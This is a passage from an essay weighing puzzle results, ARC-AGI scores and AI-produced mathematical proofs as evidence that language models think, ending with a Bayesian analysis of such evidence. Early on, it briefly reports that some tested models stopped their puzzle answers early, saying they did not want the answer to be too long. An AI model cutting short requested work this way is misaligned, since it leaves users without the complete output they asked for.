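The mathematician's blog post responded to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study by Apple researchers (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested models that write a long chain of thought before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles that they could make longer step by step, with 25 attempts at each size.

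In every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost nothing beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of room for longer ones. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

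Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that much of the collapse came from the design of the tests. Each move takes about ten tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens fits the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk solution but not the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. Some models also stopped early, writing that they did not want to make the answer too long.

Another of Apple's puzzles, River Crossing, was worse affected. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues counted the models' answers to these versions as failures.

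Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models could have remembered it rather than worked it out. Even so, the result shows that a model can state the general method while failing to write out the moves.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the stacks of more than 12 disks. They pointed out that the models made their first mistake long before reaching the token limit, typically at about move 40 of 255 with eight disks. Lawsen had acknowledged that most models collapsed on puzzles well below the size that would reach the limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also supports Shojaee and colleagues on this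 point. None of the answers in its Tower of Hanoi tests were cut off, and token limits were not the main cause of failure.

Independent mistakes at a constant rate can't explain the collapse either. A model that made one mistake in every 40 moves would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about 46 per cent of the time, yet Claude almost always solved it. The models must have made more mistakes per move as the stack grew.

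Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked it for only a few moves at a time, starting from the position it had already reached, so it didn't have to write very long answers. It still failed consistently at Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks. But it solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. So a longer puzzle isn't always harder, and failing at a certain length doesn't by itself show that a model lacks the method.

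### Carrying out a plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tried to separate finding a plan from carrying it out. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, told them which words to look up, and had them keep a running total, so the models only had to work out the next sum. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 steps it had made a mistake in more than half of the attempts.

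The mistakes were not fully independent. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the record of earlier steps, the models made more mistakes at later ones. This is an important difference from people, who usually get better at a routine task as they go. Qwen3 models that wrote a chain of thought at each step did not become less accurate after earlier mistakes. A separate test measured how many numbers a model could add up in one response with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432.

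Small differences in reliability at each step have a large effect on long puzzles. If slips were independent, a model that slipped once in every 100 steps would have an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. A model that slipped once in every 1,000 steps would have the same chance of completing 693. A model that fails on a long puzzle may therefore be almost as good at each step as one that succeeds.

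In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't write a long chain of thought. Each request gave the model the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated each request until one answer had come up three more times than any other.

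The model got about one step in 1,000 wrong. When Meyerson and colleagues ran it twice on the same 10,000 random steps, it never got the same step wrong twice. This is what we would expect from slips, since a gap in the model's method would cause errors on the same steps each time. But the researchers supplied the strategy, and voting corrected the slips. The experiment therefore shows that the model could apply a method, but not that it could find one or follow it without help.

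The result also doesn't explain why Gemini failed when it had to produce only a few moves at a time. It might have chosen the wrong moves, or chosen well but lost track of where the disks were. *LEAD* (2026) describes a version of the test that distinguishes these errors by having the model write both the move and the resulting position. A model that keeps choosing the wrong move from a position it has recorded correctly has a problem with the method itself.

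### Errors that count against thought

Among wrong answers, those that show no method are the strongest evidence against thinking. Mistakes in carrying out a method are much weaker evidence, because people who are clearly thinking often make them.

Scientific American's *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here's Why* describes both kinds of wrong answer, which a journalist got from ChatGPT in 2023. One puzzle asks how far apart two missiles are a minute before they collide, if they start 1,317 miles apart and fly towards each other at 9,000 and 21,000 miles an hour. ChatGPT correctly worked out that they cover 500 miles in a minute, which is the answer, but then subtracted it from 1,317. The calculation was sensible apart from that last step. Another puzzle replaces each digit in a sum with a letter. ChatGPT suggested that one letter might stand for 47, though it then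 rejected this, and it kept guessing even after the journalist gave it two of the digits. These answers show hardly any grasp of what would count as a solution. Models have improved a lot since then, but the distinction is still useful.

A wrong answer often fits several explanations, so a tester needs more puzzles to tell them apart. Suppose a model answers the diamond puzzle with 7, as the pupil did who moved a term across the equals sign without changing its sign. On the puzzle x ◇ 3 = 7 ◇ x, the correct answer is 6, but the same mistake would give 9. If the model answers 9, it has a faulty method. If it answers 6 and gets most other puzzles right, the 7 was probably a slip. If its answers have nothing to do with the rule or the numbers, or it answers 4 every time, it has shown no method. Ordinary answers to altered arithmetic fall in between, since they may come from a familiar method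 that the model has failed to replace.

Repeating the same puzzle also helps, because slips should vary from one attempt to the next. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* compares how often models solve a problem on one attempt with how often they solve it at least once in 32. For long multiplications, one success in 32 attempts is good evidence of a method, since nobody could guess the answer. It is almost no evidence for the diamond puzzle, because someone picking whole numbers from 1 to 10 at random would hit the right answer at least once in 32 attempts about 97 per cent of the time.

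Methodical mistakes don't show that a system thinks, because an equation-solving program with a faulty part would make them too. Wrong answers without any method are evidence only against thought about that kind of puzzle, since a person who has no idea how to start one puzzle may guess and then think hard about the next.

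## Whether harder or different tasks are better evidence

A task isn't better evidence of thinking just because people find it hard. Few people can multiply two 20-digit numbers in their heads, but a simple program does it instantly. Many people would still rather judge a model by something more demanding than arithmetic, because even a long run of arithmetic answers, though easy to mark, can fit several explanations. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026) recalls headlines about whether the machine was truly intelligent and says the answer was mostly no.

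Three questions help to compare tasks:

1. Would a system that doesn't think probably fail?
2. Do beings that everyone agrees can think usually succeed?
3. Can developers train a system for the task directly?

Solving a puzzle is strong evidence of thinking only if systems that don't think rarely solve it, and failing is evidence against thinking only if most thinkers succeed. Training also matters, because a system that has practised on millions of examples may solve the puzzle in a way that no person does.

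The diamond puzzle does poorly on all three criteria. A program of a few dozen lines could read and solve every puzzle of that form. Adults who remember their algebra would succeed, but young children and crows, who also think, would fail. Developers could easily generate and mark a million practice puzzles. The puzzle is better evidence about a system that nobody prepared for it, since most programs that don't think can't read the question.

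### Learning an unfamiliar game

The AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill at any one task shows little, because developers can give a system enough practice at the task or build the skill in. He thinks a better sign of intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, and he based a series of tests called ARC-AGI on this principle. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. This is like a diamond puzzle that gives examples instead of the rule, except that the solver can't rely on school algebra.

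ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out how things behave, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of the games.

A model's score depends heavily on the software around it. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself, while a second setup uses an adapter that also preserves its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. The table combines ARC Prize's September results for GPT-6 Astra with the December results for two newer models reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

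| Model | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the standard setup, 81.2 per cent.

The adapter only stops the model from losing its train of thought, which a human player keeps without trying. It doesn't solve anything for the model, as a calculator would, so the higher scores are the fairer comparison with people. GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and made up its own shorthand for tracking and planning. It also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. By that measure it learned the games more efficiently than a typical person, although it had first trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

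Some simple systems can solve a fraction of the grid puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to fit the examples. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with about 30 seconds of computing time on each. They take this as a sign that symbolic search can show some intelligence, but a sceptic could equally conclude that some of the puzzles don't require any. The program failed on most of the puzzles, though, so a score above 90 per cent is still hard to explain in the same way.

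Training is a bigger problem for the test, because anyone can practise on similar puzzles even though the final ones are secret. The winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries to this year's two contests. After so much effort on one kind of puzzle, a high score is weaker evidence of a general ability to learn than it would have been when the puzzles were unfamiliar.

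### Proving what nobody had proved

A problem that no mathematician has solved demands more novelty than a puzzle with a new rule. Progress towards such problems was very fast. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. Critics said that olympiad problems are more like homework than research. This is a fair objection to the idea that the models could advance mathematics, but it has little bearing on whether they think, because the teenagers who win gold medals are certainly thinking and don't advance mathematics either.

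In early 2026, eleven mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, using ten small results from their own unpublished papers so that no model could have seen the proofs. Publicly available chatbots proved two of the ten. Using their best systems, OpenAI's team proved five and Google's proved six. In June, the best model proved six of ten in a second set, and *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that top mathematicians were still ahead.

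That comparison was soon out of date. Williams (2026) recounts the following months in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids, and in October it released hundreds of results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

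The Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function is zero. The locations of those zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the right statement and that the proof is valid. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, had already compiled all 175,187 parts of the proof without errors.

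*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's announcement, in which he explains how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had been combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the project to the right full-scale counterpart of that setting. From then on, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". He mentions tens of surprising contributions and describes one.

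The proof derives from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem, which relies on multiplicity. The expression (x − 3)², for example, has a zero of multiplicity two at x = 3, meaning that it counts as two zeros. A polynomial of degree 100 can have at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a zero of multiplicity ten at every point of some set, the set has at most ten points. High multiplicity therefore tightly limits the number of points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity, so Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a chain of constructions called theta lifts. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

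Accounts of the human contribution differ. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, describes it as "judicious and patient prompting", whereas Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. Alpöge's description fits Quanta's view better, since choosing the setting was a mathematical decision. His guidance was still very different from the help that Clever Hans received, because nobody knew a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that they could have given away.

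Someone who wants to judge a model's work alone can look at other results. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine, noted that the model had used difficult mathematics produced by people, but thought no human should get credit for the solution itself.

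It is hard to see how the simplest kind of system could have found such proofs. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each either an axiom or a logical consequence of earlier ones. A program could in principle write out and check every possible list, and it would eventually prove every provable theorem without any insight. But with just ten options at each step, a proof of 100 steps would be one of 10¹⁰⁰ lists, so this program, like Block's lookup machine, could not work in practice. A guided search, like Deep Blue's, is more realistic. Someone who denies that Deep Blue thought would need to know how closely Claude's work resembled such a search before judging whether Claude did.

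Nearly everyone who can think would fail to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so a model's failure to prove it isn't evidence that the model doesn't think. Developers can't have a model practise on the proof of an open problem, but they can have it practise proving things in general, because a proof checker can mark any number of attempts. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything that can be definitely tested. If so, new theorems are excellent evidence of mathematical ability, but weaker evidence that a model can do equally well on tasks that can't be definitely tested.

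### Inventing a useful concept

Some mathematicians think that proving theorems was never the hardest part of their work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes one of his best results, which took only a few pages of fairly ordinary algebra to prove. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He later used one of those definitions to settle a classical problem, and other mathematicians built on the definitions in a 700-page book.

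Even the diamond puzzle allows a very small invention. Someone who solves several of them might notice that with the rule 3a − b, x is always 3/(3 + 1), or three-quarters, of the way from the first number in the equation to the second. If those numbers are 1 and 5, x is 4. With the rule 3a + b, the fraction becomes 3/(3 − 1), or one and a half, so x is 7, which is beyond the 5. Naming this fraction would let the solver answer new puzzles quickly and see why changing one sign moves x so far. The equation-solving program gets every answer right but never comes up with the fraction.

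It can take years to discover whether a mathematical concept is useful, so developers would find it hard to train a model directly to invent good ones. In this respect, a good concept is better evidence of thinking than a proof. But the delay also means that people have to judge the concept, and they may disagree. Most people never invent a mathematical concept that others adopt, so a model's failure to do so is weak evidence that it doesn't think.

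After the first round of First Proof, one of its organisers, Mohammed Abouzaid, compared the models' proofs to nineteenth-century mathematics. The proofs combined existing tools in new ways, where a mathematician would often create a new concept. Idrissi (2026), who uses models a great deal in research, wrote in October in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that they had shown little sign of sustained theory-building. By contrast, Physics World describes a model's solution to an Erdős problem that people had failed to solve for 60 years. They had all started from Erdős's own probabilistic approach, but the model took a different route, and its solution was less than a page long.

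The Riemann proof may also contain something new. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Using theta lifts in place of multiplicity sounds like such a connection, but Alpöge and Claude found this one together, and mathematicians have only begun to study what else it can be used for. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test for new ideas more directly.

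### Acting and learning over time

Another proposal is to watch what a system does over weeks or months, as it pursues goals, makes mistakes and learns from them. Nearly all the beings we agree can think, including young children and crows, do well on this test, while simple machines do badly. A thermostat, for example, can run for years without learning anything about the house.

ARC-AGI-3 tests a small part of this, since a player has to act to find out the rules. OpenAI's experience with the test is a reason not to read too much into a failure. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, yet did badly on these simple games. The low scores were due to the settings, and the model's score tripled when OpenAI let it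 retain its reasoning and condense long histories. It then completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup.

People with severe amnesia can't form lasting new memories, but they can still reason about what is in front of them. A language model whose weights no longer change is similar, because it can learn from experience only through what it keeps in its notes or its conversation. If a model fails to learn over several months, that might show only that it lacks long-term memory rather than the ability to think.

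Success over such a period would be harder to dismiss, because the system would keep facing situations that nobody had prepared it for. But people would disagree about what had gone well, and a model working in the real world usually has human help. A game or a puzzle is much easier to control.

### Whether people have to understand a proof

The Riemann result has not persuaded everyone that AI has achieved something important. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians value a proof because it gives readers reasons to believe a theorem that don't depend on anyone's word. In principle, a reader can go through it alone and see that the theorem is true. For this to be possible, proofs have had to be intelligible and shareable. Many mathematicians regard fully formal proofs as the ideal, but De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the flood of AI-generated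 formal proofs may lead them to reconsider what they want from a proof.

The Riemann proof was hard to read when it appeared. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline of the argument "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, though Alpöge expected most of it to be unnecessary.

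Anyone with a suitable computer can run the checkers, so nobody has to take Alpöge's word for the result. But a person who runs them still has to trust them, and would not see why the theorem is true. De Toffoli and Duede are right that something valuable is missing. Whether that is a reason not to call the Lean code a proof depends partly on the definition of "proof", and the code meets Hilbert's.

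None of this settles whether Claude thought. De Toffoli and Duede's claim is about what a proof gives its readers, while ascribing thought is a judgement about the proof's producer. A mathematician could think for years and leave notes in a shorthand nobody can read, and a photocopier can produce a clear proof without thinking. If someone now condensed the Riemann proof into a readable paper, it would meet De Toffoli and Duede's standard, but that wouldn't change what Claude did in November.

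Joseph Howlett, who covers mathematics for Scientific American, says of some AI proofs that every step makes sense but the reader never sees the whole picture, and that perhaps the AI never saw it either. An examiner could test Howlett's suggestion about the AI by asking it for the proof's main idea, or for what would go wrong if one assumption were dropped. A long, shapeless proof is weak evidence that the AI missed the whole picture, since people also write shapeless first drafts. The one-page solution to the Erdős problem is evidence against applying Howlett's suggestion to every AI proof.

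Mathematicians who work with the models tend to give the results more weight. Idrissi defends the results but makes no claim about whether the models think. Idrissi sees no good reason to let a machine prove a minor lemma but not a main theorem, and says that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even if its proof explains little. But Idrissi would regard the work as unfinished without an understanding of why the statement was true. Idrissi also finds that models need a lot of supervision, because pages of sensible mathematics can contain one hidden mistake.

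Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, goes further, expecting people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in perhaps their hardest mental endeavour. Even overtaking humans could mean only that AI now gets better results. Alpöge's testimony is more direct evidence of thought, because he worked with Claude for months and could judge whether its suggestions suited the problem, much as an expert does in an oral examination. But he works for the company that makes Claude, so a published record of their conversations would be stronger evidence than his account.

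### Being moved by a theorem but not a puzzle

Someone can consistently accept the proof of a theorem as evidence of thinking but not the solution to a puzzle. They may believe that a short program could solve any diamond puzzle, but that only something that thinks could find a proof that had eluded mathematicians for more than 160 years. They don't have to claim that thinking begins at some level of difficulty, because they can say that the proof is better at ruling out explanations that don't involve thinking.

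It can be reasonable to treat a simple puzzle as better evidence than a difficult proof, even though a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can surely solve 3x − 1 = 15 − x. A tester can give a model a puzzle to solve without human help, vary it a hundred times and trace some of what happens inside the network, none of which is easy with a proof of 17 million lines. Someone who follows Chollet may also care more about how quickly a model learns an unfamiliar game than about a skill it has practised heavily. Before OpenAI changed the two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol looked like a system that could prove theorems but not learn simple games.

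Other reasons for dismissing the theorem apply equally to the puzzle. If the proof doesn't count because a computer program produced it, or because the model learned from human writing, then a model's answer of 4 doesn't count either. A person who holds the denial view can accept this and reject both as evidence. But someone who rejects the theorem for one of these reasons, and says a new enough puzzle would be convincing, has to explain what the puzzle could show that the theorem didn't.

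## How beliefs about mechanism change what a correct answer proves

People who dismiss both the theorem and the puzzle often argue that a language model is only gradient descent and pattern matching, so nothing it produces could be evidence of thought. Gradient descent is how developers trained the model, while pattern matching is supposed to be how it works now. The two claims have different effects on how strong the answer x = 4 is as evidence of thought.

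### What training leaves open

Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights during training, and those weights no longer change by the time the model answers the diamond puzzle. Calling the model "gradient descent" therefore describes how it became able to answer the puzzle, but not what it does when it answers.

The same training method can also produce very different networks. Gradient descent produced both Barron and White's larger networks, which memorised their sums and failed on the four they hadn't seen, and the networks that add by rotating around a clock face. Someone who knows only that a network was trained by gradient descent can't tell whether it memorised its sums or learned a way to add.

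Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training with evolution, which shaped human brains by favouring survival and reproduction. A person doing a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction, and a network trained to predict tokens similarly needn't contain anything like a thought about which token is likely. The post's best example is a study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction, but nobody could have worked out Claude's method from the phrase "next-token predictor". Claude represents positions in the line on curves that wind through six dimensions, and compares them by rotating the curves.

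The post goes further and claims that what training builds, in people and AIs alike, looks like "good, normal thinking". The comparison with evolution doesn't support this, because evolution produced both animals that think and animals that don't, such as jellyfish.

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that a system trained to predict human writing can do more than imitate the writers. Its example is a list on the internet in which each line has the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves. The writer could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8633. A model reading from left to right sees 8633 first and has to find the factors, which is harder. The post accepts that models will fail at this when the primes are large. The example therefore shows that the training task doesn't limit a model to human ability, but it doesn't show how capable any particular model is.

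### What "pattern matching" can mean

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) uses "pattern matching" to mean retrieving responses seen in training based on surface features, instead of adapting flexibly to the question. In this sense, pattern matching is clearly an alternative to thinking. The paper cites findings that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and that small changes in formatting can drastically affect accuracy.

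This definition combines recall, where a model repeats a stored answer, with surface similarity, where it answers 4 because the question looks like another whose answer was 4.

An old riddle shows how surface likeness can mislead a model. A father dies in a car crash and his son needs an operation, but the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) report that models kept giving this answer when people changed the riddle so that the mother had died, or stressed that the surgeon was male. They compare this with how people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. Nobody infers that these people can't think, only that they didn't think carefully enough about that question. A model's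 mistake on the riddle supports a similarly limited conclusion.

"Pattern matching" can also mean using abstract structure. A pupil who looks at 3x − 1 = 15 − x and sees an equation with the unknown on both sides has matched a pattern. The pattern doesn't depend on the numbers or the letter x, and recognising it tells her which method to use. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that neural networks, human and artificial, solve problems in this way, and that it is neither shallow nor a fallback. On this account, people and models match a problem to knowledge at various levels of abstraction, so the problem's subject matter should affect their answers even when its logical form stays the same. If a model solves an equation more easily when it is about sharing sweets than when it is about unfamiliar quantities, this wouldn't show that the model reasons less than people do.

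Of the possible explanations for a correct answer, only recall and surface likeness are alternatives to thinking. A model that recalled the number 4 didn't work it out, but one that recognised the equation's structure and applied a suitable method may or may not have thought, since the equation-solving program also uses structure. Changing the minus in the rule to a plus helps to show whether a model relied on surface likeness or used the structure.

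*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) observes that people seem to learn everything from concrete regularities to abstract principles, with no definite point at which pattern matching becomes abstraction. The paper therefore uses tasks, similar to learning an invented language, that a solver can learn from instructions but whose correct answers would be unlikely continuations of ordinary text. Models sometimes matched the answer key exactly or came close. Redefining + so that 2 + 1 is 5 applies the same idea to arithmetic, because 3 would be the more likely continuation in ordinary text.

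### When an account of training replaces thinking

Grzankowski and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, examine arguments that use a model's origins or mechanism to dismiss its behaviour as evidence of thinking. Some of these arguments claim that training already explains the model's answer, so there is no reason to suppose that the model also thought. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, such an argument succeeds only if the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the explanation without thinking is the better one.

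The claim that a model predicts the next token is often compatible with the claim that it worked out the answer, just as an account of a pupil's neurons is compatible with her teacher's view that she worked it out. "Predicting the next token" covers many different tasks. Completing "2 + 2 =" is both prediction and arithmetic, and a model may have learned to add because adding gave good predictions.

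If the explanations do compete, the one from training is simpler, since it doesn't mention thoughts. But simplicity decides between explanations only if they are otherwise equally good, and this one is uninformative because training to predict tokens would also have explained an answer of 7 or "banana". The hypothesis that the model has grasped the rule is riskier, because it predicts that changing the minus to a plus will change the answer to 7. Sceptics also make predictions, such as that models will fail when someone slightly alters a question. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that these predictions come from the further hypothesis that the model matches patterns superficially, not from the facts about its training.

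They accept that debunking can work for reports of experience. The training text contains many descriptions of pain and joy, which plausibly explain how a model could produce more without feeling anything. The answer to a new puzzle is harder to explain this way because the training text doesn't contain it.

According to other debunking arguments, a model's history rules out understanding. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text can't be based on an intent to communicate, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent people's intentions because this helps it predict what they write. They add that cognitive scientists can rarely say with confidence what a mental capacity requires. That is a good reason to doubt confident denials, but also confident claims that a model meets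 the requirements.

They conclude only that people can reasonably credit models with beliefs and desires in an undemanding sense. They place rational deliberation, along with consciousness, among the states that may require much more. Getting from 4x = 16 to x = 4 could count as deliberation, so even if they are right about beliefs, the case that a model thinks is still incomplete.

### How much one answer is worth

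Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how much a correct answer should change someone's mind. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 50 per cent means odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. The rule is:

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

The odds before the answer express the person's prior, or how likely they thought it was that the system thinks. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a correct answer if the system thinks, divided by the probability of one if it doesn't. For example, if a thinker would solve the diamond puzzle 80 per cent of the time and a non-thinker 4 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 80/4, or 20.

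Imagine two sceptics, Ruth and Omar. Ruth starts with a prior of 1 in 1,000 because she finds the idea of a thinking machine far-fetched, but she agrees that a non-thinker would solve the puzzle only 4 per cent of the time. One correct answer changes her odds from 1:999 to 20:999, a probability of about 2 per cent. Omar has an open mind and starts at 50 per cent, but he expects a non-thinking model to solve the puzzle 70 per cent of the time. His likelihood ratio is only 80/70, or about 1.14, so his probability rises to 53 per cent. The table also includes someone who shares Omar's prior and Ruth's view of non-thinkers.

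| Person | Prior | Non-thinker's success rate | After one correct answer | After three independent correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.1% | 4% | 2% | 89% |
| Omar | 50% | 70% | 53% | 60% |
| Omar's prior, Ruth's success rate | 50% | 4% | 95% | 99.99% |

Ruth and Omar are both unconvinced by one correct answer, but for different reasons. Ruth has a low prior, but three independent successes would multiply her odds by 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, which would take her well past 50 per cent. Omar believes that a non-thinker would probably succeed anyway, so more of the same puzzles would hardly change his mind.

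Solvers make mistakes, and these also count as evidence. A thinker with an 80 per cent success rate will typically solve four puzzles out of five. The one failure divides Ruth's odds that the solver is a thinker by 4.8, because 96 per cent of non-thinkers would fail compared with 20 per cent of thinkers. The four successes far outweigh it, and she ends at 97 per cent. Omar ends at 53 per cent, the same to the nearest point as after a single success. To persuade him, a tester needs a task that he thinks non-thinkers would usually fail.

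Beliefs about mechanism affect the likelihood ratio because "non-thinker" covers very different systems. A pocket calculator can't read the puzzle, a system that guesses whole numbers from 1 to 10 succeeds one time in ten, and the equation-solving program always succeeds. Ruth's 4 per cent is an average over all the kinds of non-thinker she thinks the model might be. If she learns that the puzzle was in the training data, she should raise this figure, perhaps above Omar's 70 per cent, and the same correct answer will prove much less. If she learns that the puzzle was new and that the model had no calculator, she may have reason to lower the figure.

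### When three puzzles count as one

Ruth can multiply by 20 three times only if the results are independent. Success on one puzzle must not make success on the next more likely, whether she assumes that the system thinks or that it doesn't. Lucky guesses are independent in this way, but successes produced by a method usually aren't.

Suppose that 4 per cent of non-thinking systems contain an equation solver that gets every diamond puzzle right, and the rest get none right. Suppose also that 80 per cent of thinkers know enough algebra to solve them all, and the others can't solve any. A system that solves the first puzzle will then certainly solve the second and third, so the likelihood ratio for all three successes is still 20, and Ruth stays at 2 per cent however many diamond puzzles she sets.

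In practice, similar puzzles fall somewhere between these extremes. A second success makes a guess less likely, but it adds less evidence than the first. Variety helps because each new kind of task can expose a different way of succeeding without thinking. After one diamond puzzle, Ruth would learn more by asking why 4 stops working when the rule changes, or by giving examples of a rule without stating it, than by choosing new numbers. A system made only to solve linear equations would fail at both of those tasks.

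The likelihood ratio is also hard to know, because nobody has a collection of systems already sorted into thinkers and non-thinkers from which to measure the 80 and 4 per cent. Bayes' rule can't settle the dispute by itself, but two people can use it to find which figure they disagree about.

### Verdicts that no answer can change

Enough evidence can overcome even an extremely low prior. Someone who starts at one in a billion would need seven independent successes, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, to get past 50 per cent. But a prior of exactly zero never changes, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Someone who defines "thinking" as requiring a living brain has a prior of zero that language models think. Adopting such a definition isn't irrational, but a person who does so can't also claim that the models' answers have been too weak to persuade them, because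 no answers could have been strong enough.

A correct answer also adds no evidence about whether a program thinks once we know how the program produces it. Someone who has read the equation-solving program's code already knows that it will print 4 and how, so watching it do so gives them no further reason to believe that it has thoughts or that it doesn't. If two people who have read the code still disagree about whether it thinks, they disagree about what thinking requires, and another puzzle won't resolve that.

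Searle believes that language models are already in the same position as this program, because he only needs to know that a program accounts for everything they do. A process theorist also needs to know how they solve a puzzle. Researchers have found some of the circuits that models use for arithmetic, but they can't yet describe everything a large model does to solve a puzzle. Until they can, its answers are still evidence about its methods.

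Gilestro describes another way to reach a verdict that no evidence can change. Saying that a system only mimics intelligence implies that it lacks some property that a truly intelligent system has. Suppose this property makes no difference to the system's behaviour or to anything researchers could find inside it. Every observation is then equally probable with or without the property, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and people keep their initial beliefs. Gilestro compares the property to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. Electrons and dark matter are also unobservable, but they have effects in many different situations. He concludes, by Ockham's razor, that we shouldn't posit a property only to protect a verdict.

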